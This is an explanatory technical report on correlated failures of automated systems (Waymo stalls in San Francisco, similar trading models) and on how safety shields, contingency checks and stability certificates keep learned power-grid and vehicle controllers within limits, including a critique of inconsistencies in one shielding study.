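Waymo's cars caused trouble in San Francisco twice more in 2026, and neither case clearly repeats the blackout. On 4 July, dozens of them got stuck in heavy traffic around a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that some cars ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow, and that a long line of stalled Waymos blocked a key connecting road. Uber, a competitor, complained to the city, and the president of the city's Board of Supervisors called the cars only one of several causes.

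This case fits the mechanism only in part. Many similar cars were in one place, but largely because many passengers wanted to go there, and a flat battery is not a cautious reaction to a shared signal. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the head of the firefighters' union said he had seen lines of driverless cars come to a halt because the first one didn't know what to do. One car can block others in this way without any surge in requests. A backlog of requests may have formed that night, since many people in the area lost phone service and Koopman estimated that Waymo had only a few dozen remote assistants. But Koopman was discussing what would happen if 100 cars got stuck together, so his remark doesn't show that a backlog did form.

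The flooding on 18 November is a closer match for many copies reacting at once. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars stalled on Oak Street and that one blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. It is sensible for one car to stop at water of unknown depth, but the storm gave many cars the same reason to stop on the same morning.

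The evidence for a queue is weaker. The passenger could not reach support and guessed that too many people were calling, but rider support is separate from the staff who answer the cars' requests. Waymo also acted earlier than in December. It paused service at about 11 a.m. and said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, a summary of press reports. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Waymo agreed to pause before the next storm. Pausing prevents the surge, but it takes away the service when people may need it and only works for events that someone can forecast.

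### Similar trading models

Financial markets can have a similar problem if many firms use models that react alike, even if each model is reasonable on its own. Suppose ten funds hold the same share, and each fund's sale lowers the price by 1% of its starting price. If all ten sell once the price has fallen 5%, the fall grows to 15%. If their thresholds are instead 5%, 7%, 9% and so on, the first sale takes the fall to 6% and nobody else sells.

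In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that more advanced AI-based trading could in future lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike in a crisis, amplifying it. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from major economies, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data.

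The historical evidence mostly concerns strategies that people designed. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, examined a week in which several hedge funds with quantitative share-trading strategies lost heavily while the wider market moved little. They had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. They hypothesise that one or more large funds sold quickly, which moved prices against funds with similar holdings and led them to sell too.

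In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat classic studies of herding, which means following other traders against one's own information. The models relied more on their private information than human participants had, although they could herd when instructed to maximise profit. This is somewhat reassuring about imitation, but copies of one model may still all sell after reading the same news, even if they never see each other's trades.

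## Checking each action against safety limits

In most of the failures described so far, nothing checked the controller's action before it took effect. Adding such a check is the simplest defence. Power grids are a good place to study it, because grid operators already depend on these checks and researchers have begun to build them around learned policies.

### Three checks of increasing strength

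The weakest check limits the action itself. For example, a power station may raise its output by no more than a fixed amount each minute. Such a limit needs no model of the system, so it takes little computation and is hard to get wrong. But it doesn't account for the state of the system, so it treats opening a power line the same way whether the line is almost idle or carries a third of a city's electricity.

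A stronger check uses a model to predict the state that an action would produce, and compares that state with the system's limits. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three constraints for a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity over long distances: lines must not carry so much power that they overheat, voltages must stay within a safe range, and generation must match demand. A line's loading is the power it carries as a percentage of its rating, so a loading above 100% is an overload.

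A contingency check also predicts what would happen if a component failed after the action. If f(s, a) is the predicted state after action a in state s, and f_c(s, a) is the same prediction with component c lost, the next-state check requires f(s, a) to stay within every limit. The contingency check also requires this of f_c(s, a) for every c, so a grid with 268 lines that might fail needs 269 predictions for each action instead of one. Engineers call a grid that passes "N-1 secure", because it can lose any one of its N components without exceeding a limit.

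### How a shield works

A shield applies one of these checks automatically, between the policy and the system:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts the state that would follow.
3. If the prediction respects every limit, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. Otherwise the shield vetoes the action and substitutes the nearest permitted one, such as the one that differs from the proposal in the fewest switches.

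The shield doesn't depend on how the policy reached its proposal, so it works equally well with a neural network or a hand-written rule. The last step is difficult because there may be no permitted action. For example, if a storm brings down one power line and overloads another, even doing nothing breaks the limit.

### Malik's test on simulated grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. The policies were trained by reinforcement learning on a small grid with 14 buses. According to the paper's appendix, they could either do nothing or disconnect one line. Before each action, the shield simulated one five-minute step ahead and blocked the action if any line would exceed its limit. A run ended after 200 steps, or about 17 hours of simulated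 time, unless the grid collapsed first.

Malik compared a "flat" policy, which chose grid actions directly, with a "hierarchical" one, which chose from a short list of abstract actions that a lower layer then carried out. In the table, peak loading is the highest loading of any line during a run, averaged over runs.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
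| Normal operation | Flat | 164.3 | 92% | none |
| | Flat with shield | 187.6 | 89% | not given |
| | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 96% | not given |
| Forced line outage | Flat | 50.4 | 121% | none |
| | Flat with shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical with shield | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large unseen grid | Flat | 200.0 | 88% | none |
| | Shield only | 200.0 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical | 200.0 | 98% | none |
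| | Hierarchical with shield | 200.0 | 87% | 12.4 |

The clearest evidence that a shield helps comes from the outage test, where adding one tripled the flat policy's survival. But peak loading with the shield still averaged 114%, although Malik describes safety as guaranteed regardless of the policy's quality. This is probably because the outage itself overloaded lines and no available action could relieve them in time.

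The hierarchical policy did much better after an outage, and the shield vetoed only one action in every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy itself. An outage test of the policy without its shield would have settled this, but Malik doesn't report one. A stricter version of the shield gave nearly the same result, with a peak loading of 83% and no vetoes.

Malik meant the large grid to show that the method transfers without retraining. Every variant survived all 200 steps there, and the flat policy without a shield did about as well as the full system, even though Malik writes that flat policies failed on this grid. The shield reduced the hierarchical policy's peak loading from 98% to 87%. On another unseen grid, which Malik doesn't identify, the shielded hierarchical policy averaged 190.2 steps, a peak loading of 84% and 0.1 vetoes.

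The samples are small, at 20 or 30 runs for most tests, and Malik doesn't report how much the runs varied. Even a controller that fails in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row without failing. The runs are also short. On the same 14-bus grid without outages, van der Sar and colleagues found that a controller that did nothing lasted for 21% of the available time on average, or roughly 1,700 steps. Malik's flat policy averaged 164 steps out of 200, so it may have been worse than doing nothing. The settings may differ between the two studies, but a policy that can only disconnect lines can make the grid less stable in many ways.

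Malik's descriptions of the tests also conflict with one another:

- The loading limit is 100% in the main text and 98% in the appendix.
- A vetoed action gives way to the nearest safe action in one description and to no action in another.
- The outage comes either at the start of a run or during it.
- One section gives five runs as the standard, but the results mention 20 and 30.
- The "shield only" controller is a random policy in some places and a trained one in others.
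- The large grid has 59 lines in one passage and 118 buses in another. van der Sar and colleagues describe it as a 36-substation grid, about a third of the 118-bus system.
- The hierarchical policy with a shield needed 10.0 vetoes per run on the large grid according to one table and 12.4 according to another.

The shield also made its forecasts with the same simulator that scored the results. Testing on a separate simulator would address this weakness. The study supports the claim that a one-step shield can help a weak policy survive an outage, but it doesn't show that the shield makes a learned policy safe.

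### What one-step forecasts can achieve

The survey by van der Sar and colleagues includes a more informative test of one-step forecasts. They built a "greedy" controller with no learning. Whenever a line's loading passes 95%, the controller simulates each of 133 possible actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted peak loading. They compared it with policies trained by reinforcement learning on the 14-bus grid, in runs about 40 times as long as Malik's.

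With no outages, the greedy controller completed every run, while the trained policies completed 79% on average. Simulation made the greedy controller slower, at about 370 milliseconds per decision compared with 2 for a trained policy. When the researchers added an opponent that disconnected lines, no controller completed a run. The greedy controller lasted for 9% of the available time, the trained policies for about 5%, and a controller that did nothing for 2%.

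One-step forecasts worked very well until lines began to fail. The opponent may have been too harsh, because earlier work found that losing certain lines leaves this grid almost impossible to operate. Still, the greedy controller chose each action for its immediate effect on loading, without accounting for which line might fail next.

### A dangerous action within every limit

Three equal lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 190 MW into a city, or about 63 MW each. A policy opens one of them, perhaps because this relieves a line elsewhere. The other two now carry 95 MW each, within their limits, so a next-state check passes the action. If one of those lines then fails, the last one has to carry all 190 MW, so it trips and the city loses its supply.

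A contingency check would have rejected the action. Before the line was disconnected, losing any one line would have left 95 MW on each of the other two. Afterwards, losing either remaining line would overload the last one by 90%. Malik's shield would have allowed the action under either version of its loading limit. Disconnecting a line is the only kind of intervention available to the policy in the appendix.

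Lowering the loading limit is not an adequate substitute. With n equal lines sharing the load, the grid survives the loss of one only if each line's loading is at most (n − 1)/n, which is 67% for three lines and 50% for two. A blanket limit of 65% would have blocked the action above, but it would still allow two lines at 60% each, where losing either would put 120 MW on the other. A limit of 50% would block that too, but it would also block the secure starting position of three lines at 63%.

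*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports a similar effect on a heavily loaded 300-bus test grid. One controller shared generation among power stations in fixed proportions. Another minimised cost while keeping lines within their limits, but ignored possible outages. With the same demand, 30% of single-line outages would overload another line under the proportional controller, compared with 61% under the cost-minimising one. Both controllers were hand-designed, but a learned policy rewarded for low cost and shielded only against immediate overloads would have the same incentive to use up spare capacity.

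The main drawback of contingency checks is computing time. On the 300-bus grid, fully calculating one outage takes about 12 milliseconds, so checking all 268 credible outages takes about 3 seconds. That is fast enough for a single proposed action, but a shield that has to search for a replacement can check only about 100 candidates in five minutes. The 36-substation competition grid has about 65,000 possible actions. The calculations are independent, so splitting them across more computers would help.

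### Safe now and able to stay safe

A state can be within every limit even though a violation has become unavoidable. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car going too fast to stop before it reaches an obstacle.

Suppose the car is 55 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and can slow by at most 5 metres per second every second. Braking at once would stop it in 40 metres. Instead, the policy keeps the car at the same speed for one more second. That would leave it 35 metres from the wall, so a one-step check predicts no collision and passes the action. Even if the car then brakes as hard as it can, it is 17.5 metres from the wall after one second and 5 metres after two, and it hits the wall during the third. A one-step check rejects an action only when it predicts a crash within the next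 step, and by then every available action leads to a crash.

A shield that looked four seconds ahead would have rejected the decision to keep going. A one-step check is also enough if engineers know the "losing set", which is Kresse and colleagues' term for the states from which a violation is eventually unavoidable. The shield can then reject any action that leads into the set. For this car, the losing set contains every state in which the stopping distance, speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate), is longer than the distance to the wall.

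For most systems nobody knows the losing set exactly, and finding it by search takes a lot of computing time. Kresse and colleagues measured how much time knowing the set saves, using five learned cruise controllers. Their method repairs a controller before use instead of vetoing its actions on the road. When formal analysis finds a possible collision, a program works backwards to an earlier point where a different action would have avoided it. For a limited range of starting distances, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average with no knowledge of the losing set, 29 seconds when the program recorded losing states as it found them, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set.

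A wider range of starting distances required looking at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible accelerations at each step, there were about 285 billion sequences, too many to search in full. The researchers cut the time to 19 seconds by considering only full braking as an alternative. This works for a car because braking is nearly always safe, but a power grid has no equivalent action. After the repairs, the average reward of the five controllers rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

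Grids also have states that are safe only for the moment. In Grid2Op, a line or substation that has just changed cannot change again until a cooldown has passed. Suppose the line that the policy opened in the three-line example has to stay open for ten steps while demand grows by 2 MW per step. By the sixth step, the two remaining lines are overloaded, and the policy cannot yet close the third.

Some learned grid controllers simulate several actions ahead. The designers of the winning controller in a 2022 competition narrowed its choice to 2,000 actions and had it use a tree search, which simulates sequences of actions and concentrates on the most promising ones. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, studied this approach and concluded that a reliable system needed rules drawn from grid engineering as well as reinforcement learning. *Physics Informed Reinforcement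 Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reduces the computation by using a neural network to predict each action's overload risk and select a few actions to consider. More specialised methods still performed better on a 118-bus grid.

### When limit checks fail

Actions can cause harm together even when each is permitted. In the earlier example, the two inverters made voltage swings grow from 1% to 1.85%, 3.4% and then 6.3%. Suppose a shield enforces the 5% limit on both buses and predicts the inverters' combined effect perfectly. It allows the first two corrections and trims the third, so the voltage reaches −5%. The inverters' next overcorrection would take the voltage to +9.25%, but the shield trims that to +5%. From then on, the voltage swings between −5% and +5% at every step, staying within the limit but never settling.

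A shield also enforces only stated limits, which engineers usually set for individual components. In Braess's example, no driver breaks any rule and no road has a limit to exceed, but the shortcut still makes every trip longer. A check on each car would veto nothing unless it had a limit on total travel time and a forecast of how thousands of other drivers would respond.

Several shielded controllers can break a limit together even if every shield works as designed. When both buses in the inverter example are 3.4% too high, a shield that models only its own inverter predicts that the proposed correction will bring its bus to −1.7%, and allows the correction. The other shield does the same, both inverters act, and the voltage drops to −6.3%. A joint shield would prevent this, but it needs communication that most local networks lack. The alternative is to give each inverter only part of the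 permitted range, which wastes capacity whenever the others are idle. Malik tested only a single controller and left multiple controllers to future work.

Finally, the forecast may be wrong. Because full calculations are slow, grid operators often screen outages with a linear estimate, which assumes that a fixed share of the lost line's power moves to each of the others. They then run the full calculation only for outages that look dangerous. Manoharan tested such a screen on a 1,354-bus grid under unusually heavy load. Of the outages that the screen skipped as safe, 33.5% would have overloaded a line. A 10% safety margin made no difference because the estimate's errors were too large. For a screen calibrated on past data, the figure was 67%.

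This matters for learned policies because deploying one changes grid conditions from those under which operators calibrated their screens. To address this, Manoharan calculates a random sample of outages in full at every decision and uses the results to decide which others to skip. If more than 15% of the skipped outages were dangerous, a random sample of 15 would include at least one dangerous outage more than 90% of the time. When the quick estimate proves unreliable on the sample, the program calculates more outages in full. On the 1,354-bus grid, this reduced the share of unchecked outages that were dangerous to 1.1%, with about half the computation of a full check.

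However, the guarantee is weaker than that of a full contingency check. In these tests, it allowed up to 15% of the skipped outages to be dangerous, with 90% confidence. When Manoharan tightened the allowance to 1%, the program had to calculate every outage on the two smaller grids. The method also checks only for overheating lines, not voltage problems.

### What grid operators use besides limit checks

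One could fairly reply to these objections that grid operators already rely on limit checks, and the power mostly stays on. According to van der Sar and colleagues, real operators typically follow the N-1 standard, which is stricter than the basic rules of the competitions that learned policies are trained for.

Operators also use other safeguards alongside these checks. Many choose generation levels with security-constrained optimisation, which accounts for possible outages from the start instead of rejecting a finished plan. In risk assessments, they weigh outages by likelihood. If a line still overloads, protection equipment can disconnect it before it is damaged, and operators can pay power stations to change their output. They also watch how the grid behaves after each action, and often rely on experience when simulation would take too long.

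Limit checks have a good record partly because of the people who decide which actions to propose. Experienced operators rarely try hundreds of unusual switching combinations to get a slightly better score. A learned policy may do that, and some of the actions it finds will look good only because the forecast is wrong about them. The record is therefore a strong reason to put contingency checks around learned policies, but weaker evidence that those checks will be enough.

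### Learned grid control in 2025 and 2026

The learned grid controllers described in this section all ran in simulation. Grid2Op simplifies the job considerably by handling voltage control and the balance between generation and demand itself. Even there, learning has not clearly beaten simpler methods. Controllers without a learned policy took second and third place in the 2022 competition, and the runners-up had tried reinforcement learning without getting better results. Van der Sar and colleagues combined the best training techniques they had tested and raised the share of completed runs on the 14-bus grid from 79% to 94%, but the greedy controller completed 100%.

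Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini attribute the limited deployment of reinforcement learning on power grids to uncertainty about how grids behave, strict physical limits, and neural networks whose decisions operators cannot interpret (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*). They are part of a group that worked with transmission operators to develop RL2Grid, a benchmark of nearly 100 tasks. In a six-substation example, they penalised policies during training whenever a line exceeded 95% of its capacity, and retrained them from states that had led to failure. Violations fell and performance improved. A penalty makes violations less likely but, unlike a shield, does not block them.

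Interest from industry and government is growing, mostly in tools that assist people. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI for managing grid operations and supporting operators in real time. PJM, which runs the transmission grid in much of the eastern United States, already uses an AI tool to review applications from new power plants. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), lists forecasting, outage planning and operator training among further uses, but adds, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

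## Proving that the whole system stays stable

A shield can keep two inverters within their voltage limits even though the voltage never settles. To rule this out, engineers need evidence about how the closed loop behaves over time, not just about each action. A stability certificate can provide that evidence for every starting point in a stated region, including those nobody has simulated.

### Energy that always falls

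We can tell that a marble rolling in a bowl will come to rest at the bottom without calculating its path, because it loses energy to friction. A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, extends this argument to other systems. It assigns a number V to every state. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step.

For a thermostat, the square of the temperature deviation works as V. Each step multiplies it by (1 − gain)², which is below 1 for any gain between 0 and 2. With a gain of 0.5, V falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step. With a gain of 2.5, V more than doubles, and the proof fails. The algebra applies to every starting temperature, not just the ones tried in a simulation.

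For complicated systems, V is hard to find by hand, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train V and the controller together. A solver then searches for a state in which V does not fall. If it finds one, training resumes with similar states added to the data. If it proves that no such state exists, V falls throughout the region, not only at the sampled points.

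The solver can search only a bounded region. For systems with functions such as sines, checking every possible state is undecidable, which means no algorithm can always settle the question. The solver also works poorly close to the target, where V barely changes. Hu and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around the target and prove stability inside it separately, by treating the system as linear there.

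Even then, the guarantee may cover less than the region searched. A marble that starts high on one side of an uneven bowl can roll out over a low part of the rim, even though it loses energy all the way. Only marbles that start below the lowest part of the rim are certain to stay in. Likewise, the guarantee covers only starting states inside the region where V is below its lowest value on the region's boundary.

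### The small-gain condition

Other proofs follow a disturbance around the loop. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018) defines the gain of a system as the worst-case ratio of the total energy of its output to the total energy of its input. This extends gain from a single reaction to the system's whole response over time.

Suppose one controller passes on at most half of any disturbance it receives, and a second returns at most 1.6 times what it receives. Each trip around the loop then leaves at most 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 of the disturbance, so the total response is at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 times the original disturbance. In general, the loop is stable if each part is stable on its own and the product of their gains (here 0.5 and 1.6) is below 1.

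If the product is above 1, the sum has no limit and the test is inconclusive. The loop may still be stable, because some of the effects may cancel and the test uses only their sizes.

### The slope limit for voltage controllers

The constrained voltage controllers of Cui and colleagues stayed stable because their design obeyed a theorem. Each controller's correction uᵢ depends only on the voltage deviation vᵢ at its own bus, and has to meet three conditions:

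- The correction is zero when the deviation is zero.
- It increases as the deviation increases.
- Its slope stays below a limit kᵢ.

The limits have to satisfy diag(k) ≺ 2X⁻¹. Here diag(k) is a matrix with the limits on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and X⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix that describes how the inverters affect each bus. The symbol ≺ means that for every list of numbers w, other than all zeros,

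k₁w₁² + k₂w₂² + … < 2wᵀX⁻¹w.

If these conditions hold, the target voltage is "locally exponentially stable", meaning that small errors die out at least as fast as if they shrank by a fixed percentage each step. The proof relies on each controller's response being almost linear for small deviations. Each step then multiplies the errors by approximately I − XS, where I is the identity matrix and S holds the controllers' slopes. The conditions keep every eigenvalue of this matrix between −1 and 1, so any small error dies out.

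In the two-bus example, X = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. The test is strictest when both buses have the same error. Errors with opposite signs would allow any limit up to 20. Setting w = (1, 1) for equal errors gives 2k < 2 × 2/1.9, so a limit shared by both inverters must be below 2/1.9, or about 1.05. A gain of 1.5 therefore fails, and an engineer who knows X can see this without running a simulation.

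Cui and colleagues build the three conditions into the neural network, so training cannot break them. The network has one hidden layer. Each unit's output is zero until the deviation passes a threshold, and then changes linearly with the deviation. The first unit's threshold is at zero, and the others are further from zero. The outputs add up to a piecewise-linear curve, and the slope of each piece is the sum of the weights of the units active there.

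Suppose three units have weights of 0.4, 0.5 and −0.6. The slopes of the three pieces are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, which all lie between 0 and 1.05, so the curve passes. If training raised the second weight to 0.8, the second slope would be 1.2 and the program would reduce that slope to 1.05. A mirrored set of units handles negative deviations.

### What the guarantee costs

A slope of 1.0 satisfies the theorem for the two-bus line but corrects errors slowly. The table shows how much of an error remains after one step.

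| Slope | One inverter on | Both on, same error at each bus | Both on, opposite errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 47% | 1% | 95% |
| 1.0 | none | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 185% | 85% |

A certificate of stability guarantees that errors die out, but that can take a long time. At a slope of 1.0, the two inverters remove only a tenth of the remaining shared error per step, so they need 22 steps to bring it from 5% to below 0.5%. One inverter alone would need a single step.

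Much of this slowness comes from the coupling between the buses and would remain without the certificate. A slope of 0.53 removes a shared error almost at once but leaves opposite errors nearly untouched, and no common slope has a better worst case than 1.0. The certificate restricts the inverters further because they cannot communicate, so each needs a limit that is safe for every slope its neighbour is allowed to use. If one inverter had a slope of 0.5, the other could safely use 1.5, but a common limit of 1.05 forbids that.

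Designers can make the limits less restrictive by giving each bus its own. Cui and colleagues choose the limits that allow the widest range of controllers, measured by the product of all the limits. In their small example with two controlled buses, a common limit would be about 2.0. Maximising the product gives limits of about 7.3 and 1.5, which nearly triples the range of permitted combinations.

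### A frequency theorem that does not depend on the layout

A stronger result is possible in frequency control. The current in a power grid alternates at a rated frequency of 50 or 60 cycles a second. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls. Batteries and solar inverters can counteract this within seconds by changing how much power they deliver.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, consider controllers that each respond only to the frequency at their own bus. Their model for bus i is

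Mᵢ × (rate of change of ωᵢ) = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Here ωᵢ is the frequency deviation, Mᵢ is the inertia of the generator, pᵢ is the supply minus the demand at the bus, and Dᵢ is the natural damping. The last term is the power that flows to neighbouring buses. It depends on the differences between the buses' phase angles θ, where a phase angle is how far a bus is through its current cycle.

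The theorem requires only that each correction uᵢ increases with the frequency deviation. The grid then has a single equilibrium, which is locally exponentially stable whatever the layout of the lines and the size of the generators. The theorem doesn't require estimating a matrix like X or putting an upper limit on the slope. The proof uses a Lyapunov function that resembles physical energy, with one term for the motion of the generators, another for the energy stored in the angle differences, and a small extra term that links the two. An increasing controller acts like friction, so this energy always decreases.

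The voltage theorem needs an upper limit on the slope because inverters correct in steps and can overshoot, while the frequency model assumes that controllers react continuously and without delay. If a frequency controller acted only every Δt seconds, it too would overshoot at slopes above roughly 2M/Δt. Any digital controller has such a limit, though the limit is high when the steps are short.

The theorem makes other simplifying assumptions:

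- The lines lose no energy.
- Every bus stays at its rated voltage, and reactive power plays no part.
- A simple equation with two variables per bus describes each generator.
- The angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees.

The paper claims that the grid returns to equilibrium from any state that meets the last of these conditions. This claim is probably too broad, because the condition doesn't limit the frequency deviations. Generators that start far too fast could push the angles past 90 degrees, and the grid might then not return to equilibrium.

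The researchers tested the method in a simulation of a New England grid with 10 generators and 39 buses, using a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof. The constrained neural controllers stayed stable, and their average cost was about 11% lower than the best linear controller's. As in the voltage study, a neural network trained without the constraint reached a steady training cost but caused very large oscillations. Each training run simulated only two seconds. Cui and colleagues explain that training can include only a finite number of runs, so a good training cost doesn't guarantee that the controller will work outside them.

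### Combining local certificates

Proving stability for a large network in a single calculation soon becomes impractical. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each vehicle, drone or inverter its own function Vᵢ and check how much it depends on its neighbours. Without outside disturbances, the condition is

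Vᵢ at the next step ≤ γᵢᵢVᵢ + the sum of γᵢⱼVⱼ over the neighbours j.

The numbers γ measure how strongly each Vⱼ affects Vᵢ, and for each unit i they must add up to less than 1. If they add up to at most 0.95, for example, the largest V in the network falls by at least 5% per step, however many units there are. An outside disturbance adds a bounded amount that doesn't grow with the size of the network. This extends string stability from lines of cars to networks of other shapes.

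To apply the condition to the two-bus line, let V at each bus be the size of its voltage error. With slope k, a bus keeps |1 − k| of its own error and receives up to 0.9k of its neighbour's. The line passes if these two fractions sum to less than 1. A slope of 1.0 passes, with a sum of 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, and a slope of 1.5 fails, with 0.5 + 1.35 = 1.85. The sum reaches 1 at a slope of 2/1.9, the same limit that the voltage theorem gives. Each inverter can do this check itself if it knows the coupling strength and its neighbour's slope.

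Zhou and colleagues train a neural network for each V, and another to approximate the system's physics from data. Because this second network is imperfect, V has to fall by an extra margin that covers its largest possible error. A verifier then searches for counterexamples. When it finds one, the program adds 20 slightly altered copies of it to the training data and trains again.

Reusing certificates saves the most time. If two units have the same physics, the same controller and the same kinds of neighbours, one certificate works for both. In a line of 50 vehicles, those of the same type and in the same relative position can therefore share most of the work. The researchers compared this shortcut with training and verifying every unit separately, with a four-hour time limit. The table gives total times for training and verification.

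| System | Units | Every unit separately | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of vehicles | 10 | 1,773 seconds | 1,108 seconds |
| Line of vehicles | 50 | timed out | 1,108 seconds |
| Drone formation | 6 | timed out | 1,200 seconds |
| Drone formation | 20 | timed out | 1,210 seconds |
| Small power grid | 10 | timed out | 920 seconds |
| Small power grid | 50 | timed out | 1,051 seconds |

With reuse, the total time for training and verification hardly depends on the number of units. For the vehicles, training took most of that time, and verifying a line of 50 took 47 seconds. For the drones and the small power grid, verification took longer than training. Without reuse, the method could not handle even six drones.

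The shortcut would help much less in a network where every unit is different. Even vehicles of the same model differ in weight and wear. To allow for this, the researchers prove that if V has a suitable bowl-like shape and the physics depends linearly on the uncertain quantities, checking the extreme cases covers everything in between.

### When a unit joins or leaves

A certificate for a fixed network may become invalid when the network changes. If a third, equally coupled bus joins the two-bus line, the common slope limit drops from 1.05 to 2/2.8, or about 0.71, so a certified slope of 1.0 is no longer safe.

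Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in networks where influence runs one way. If each driver or controller reacts only to the vehicle ahead, vehicles that join the back of a line do not affect the ones in front, so the existing certificates remain valid and only the new vehicles need checking. When five vehicles joined a line of five, this cut verification from 236 seconds to 61. Total time fell only from 1,868 seconds to 1,653, because most of that time went to training the new units. Adding one drone to a formation of three took 360 seconds instead of 706.

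Units on a power grid usually affect each other. Saccani and colleagues start with a small direct-current grid whose basic controllers already keep it stable, including when units join or leave. They add a neural layer that improves how the grid responds to disturbances. Each unit's neural controller has a gain limit calculated from its connections to its neighbours, and together these limits keep the gain of the whole layer below a chosen value.

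When a unit joins or leaves, only the units whose connections change may need new limits. In the simulated example, a sixth unit joined and connected to two of the existing five. The other three could keep their controllers unchanged, and none of the existing neural networks needed retraining. Over the 0.4 seconds after the unit joined, the largest voltage deviation was 60% smaller than with the basic controllers alone. When another unit later left, the reduction was 56%.

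Local limits can be stricter than necessary because they don't take the whole network into account. For this six-unit grid, with a target gain of 1 for the whole layer, the largest common limit was 0.289 using local information and 0.295 using the entire layout. The difference is small, and using the local limit avoids having to update every unit. But the local limit is 1/√(d(d + 1)), where d is the largest number of neighbours any unit has, so it would drop to about 0.095 in a grid where some unit had ten.

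The proof also depends on the basic controllers. If they accept a new unit that makes the grid unstable, the neural layer's gain limit doesn't help.

### Repairing controllers that fail verification

The simplest repair is to weaken the controller. If the steepest slope of a voltage controller is 1.5 and the limit is 1.05, multiplying its output by 0.69 brings the slope down to about 1.04. Jin and Lavaei do something similar during training, scaling down the weights in every layer whenever the neural network could react more strongly than the certificate allows. Their stability proof also holds while the policy is still learning, as long as its reactions stay within the certified bounds. But scaling also weakens the controller where its reactions were harmless.

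Zhou and colleagues retrain more selectively. They retrain a failed controller together with its certificate and penalise departures from the original behaviour. They tested the result on simulated lines of vehicles by varying the speed in a 15-second cycle. The original learned controller passed on swings of 4 metres per second almost unchanged, with a gain of 1.001. With swings of 7 metres per second, the gain was 4.61, so a test with only the smaller swings would have given little warning. After retraining, the gain was 0.993 in both cases.

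Kresse and colleagues aim to change even less. Their learned controllers divide all possible situations into cells and take one fixed action in each cell. A repair changes the actions in selected cells and leaves the other cells unchanged. If two repairs require different actions in the same cell, a solver looks for a combination that satisfies both. The procedure always ends, either with a verified controller or with a report that it found no repair.

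In one task, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The program fixed this in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the sampled runs almost never reached. The violation may have been a rare but real failure, since 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%. Or it may have been a false alarm, because the verifier overestimates the set of states the car can reach.

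For learned cruise control, Kresse and colleagues compared these patches with retraining guided by a verifier. Both methods produced verified controllers, but the patches changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour, while retraining changed 97%. Continuing training for 200,000 steps without a verifier produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

These repairs guarantee that a controller avoids unsafe states, which is different from guaranteeing stability. They also concern single controllers with few variables. In a coupled network, repairing one controller changes the conditions its neighbours face, so engineers would have to recheck the neighbours too.

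### Where the proofs stop applying

A proof applies to a model, which may be wrong. Suppose engineers estimate the coupling between the two buses at 0.5 when it is really 0.9. They would calculate a slope limit of 1.33 and approve a slope of 1.2, but on the real line an error shared by both buses would grow by 28% per step. Cui and colleagues suggest estimating X from smart-meter data, which might arrive only once a day. If an operator reroutes power between updates, the limits may be out of date.

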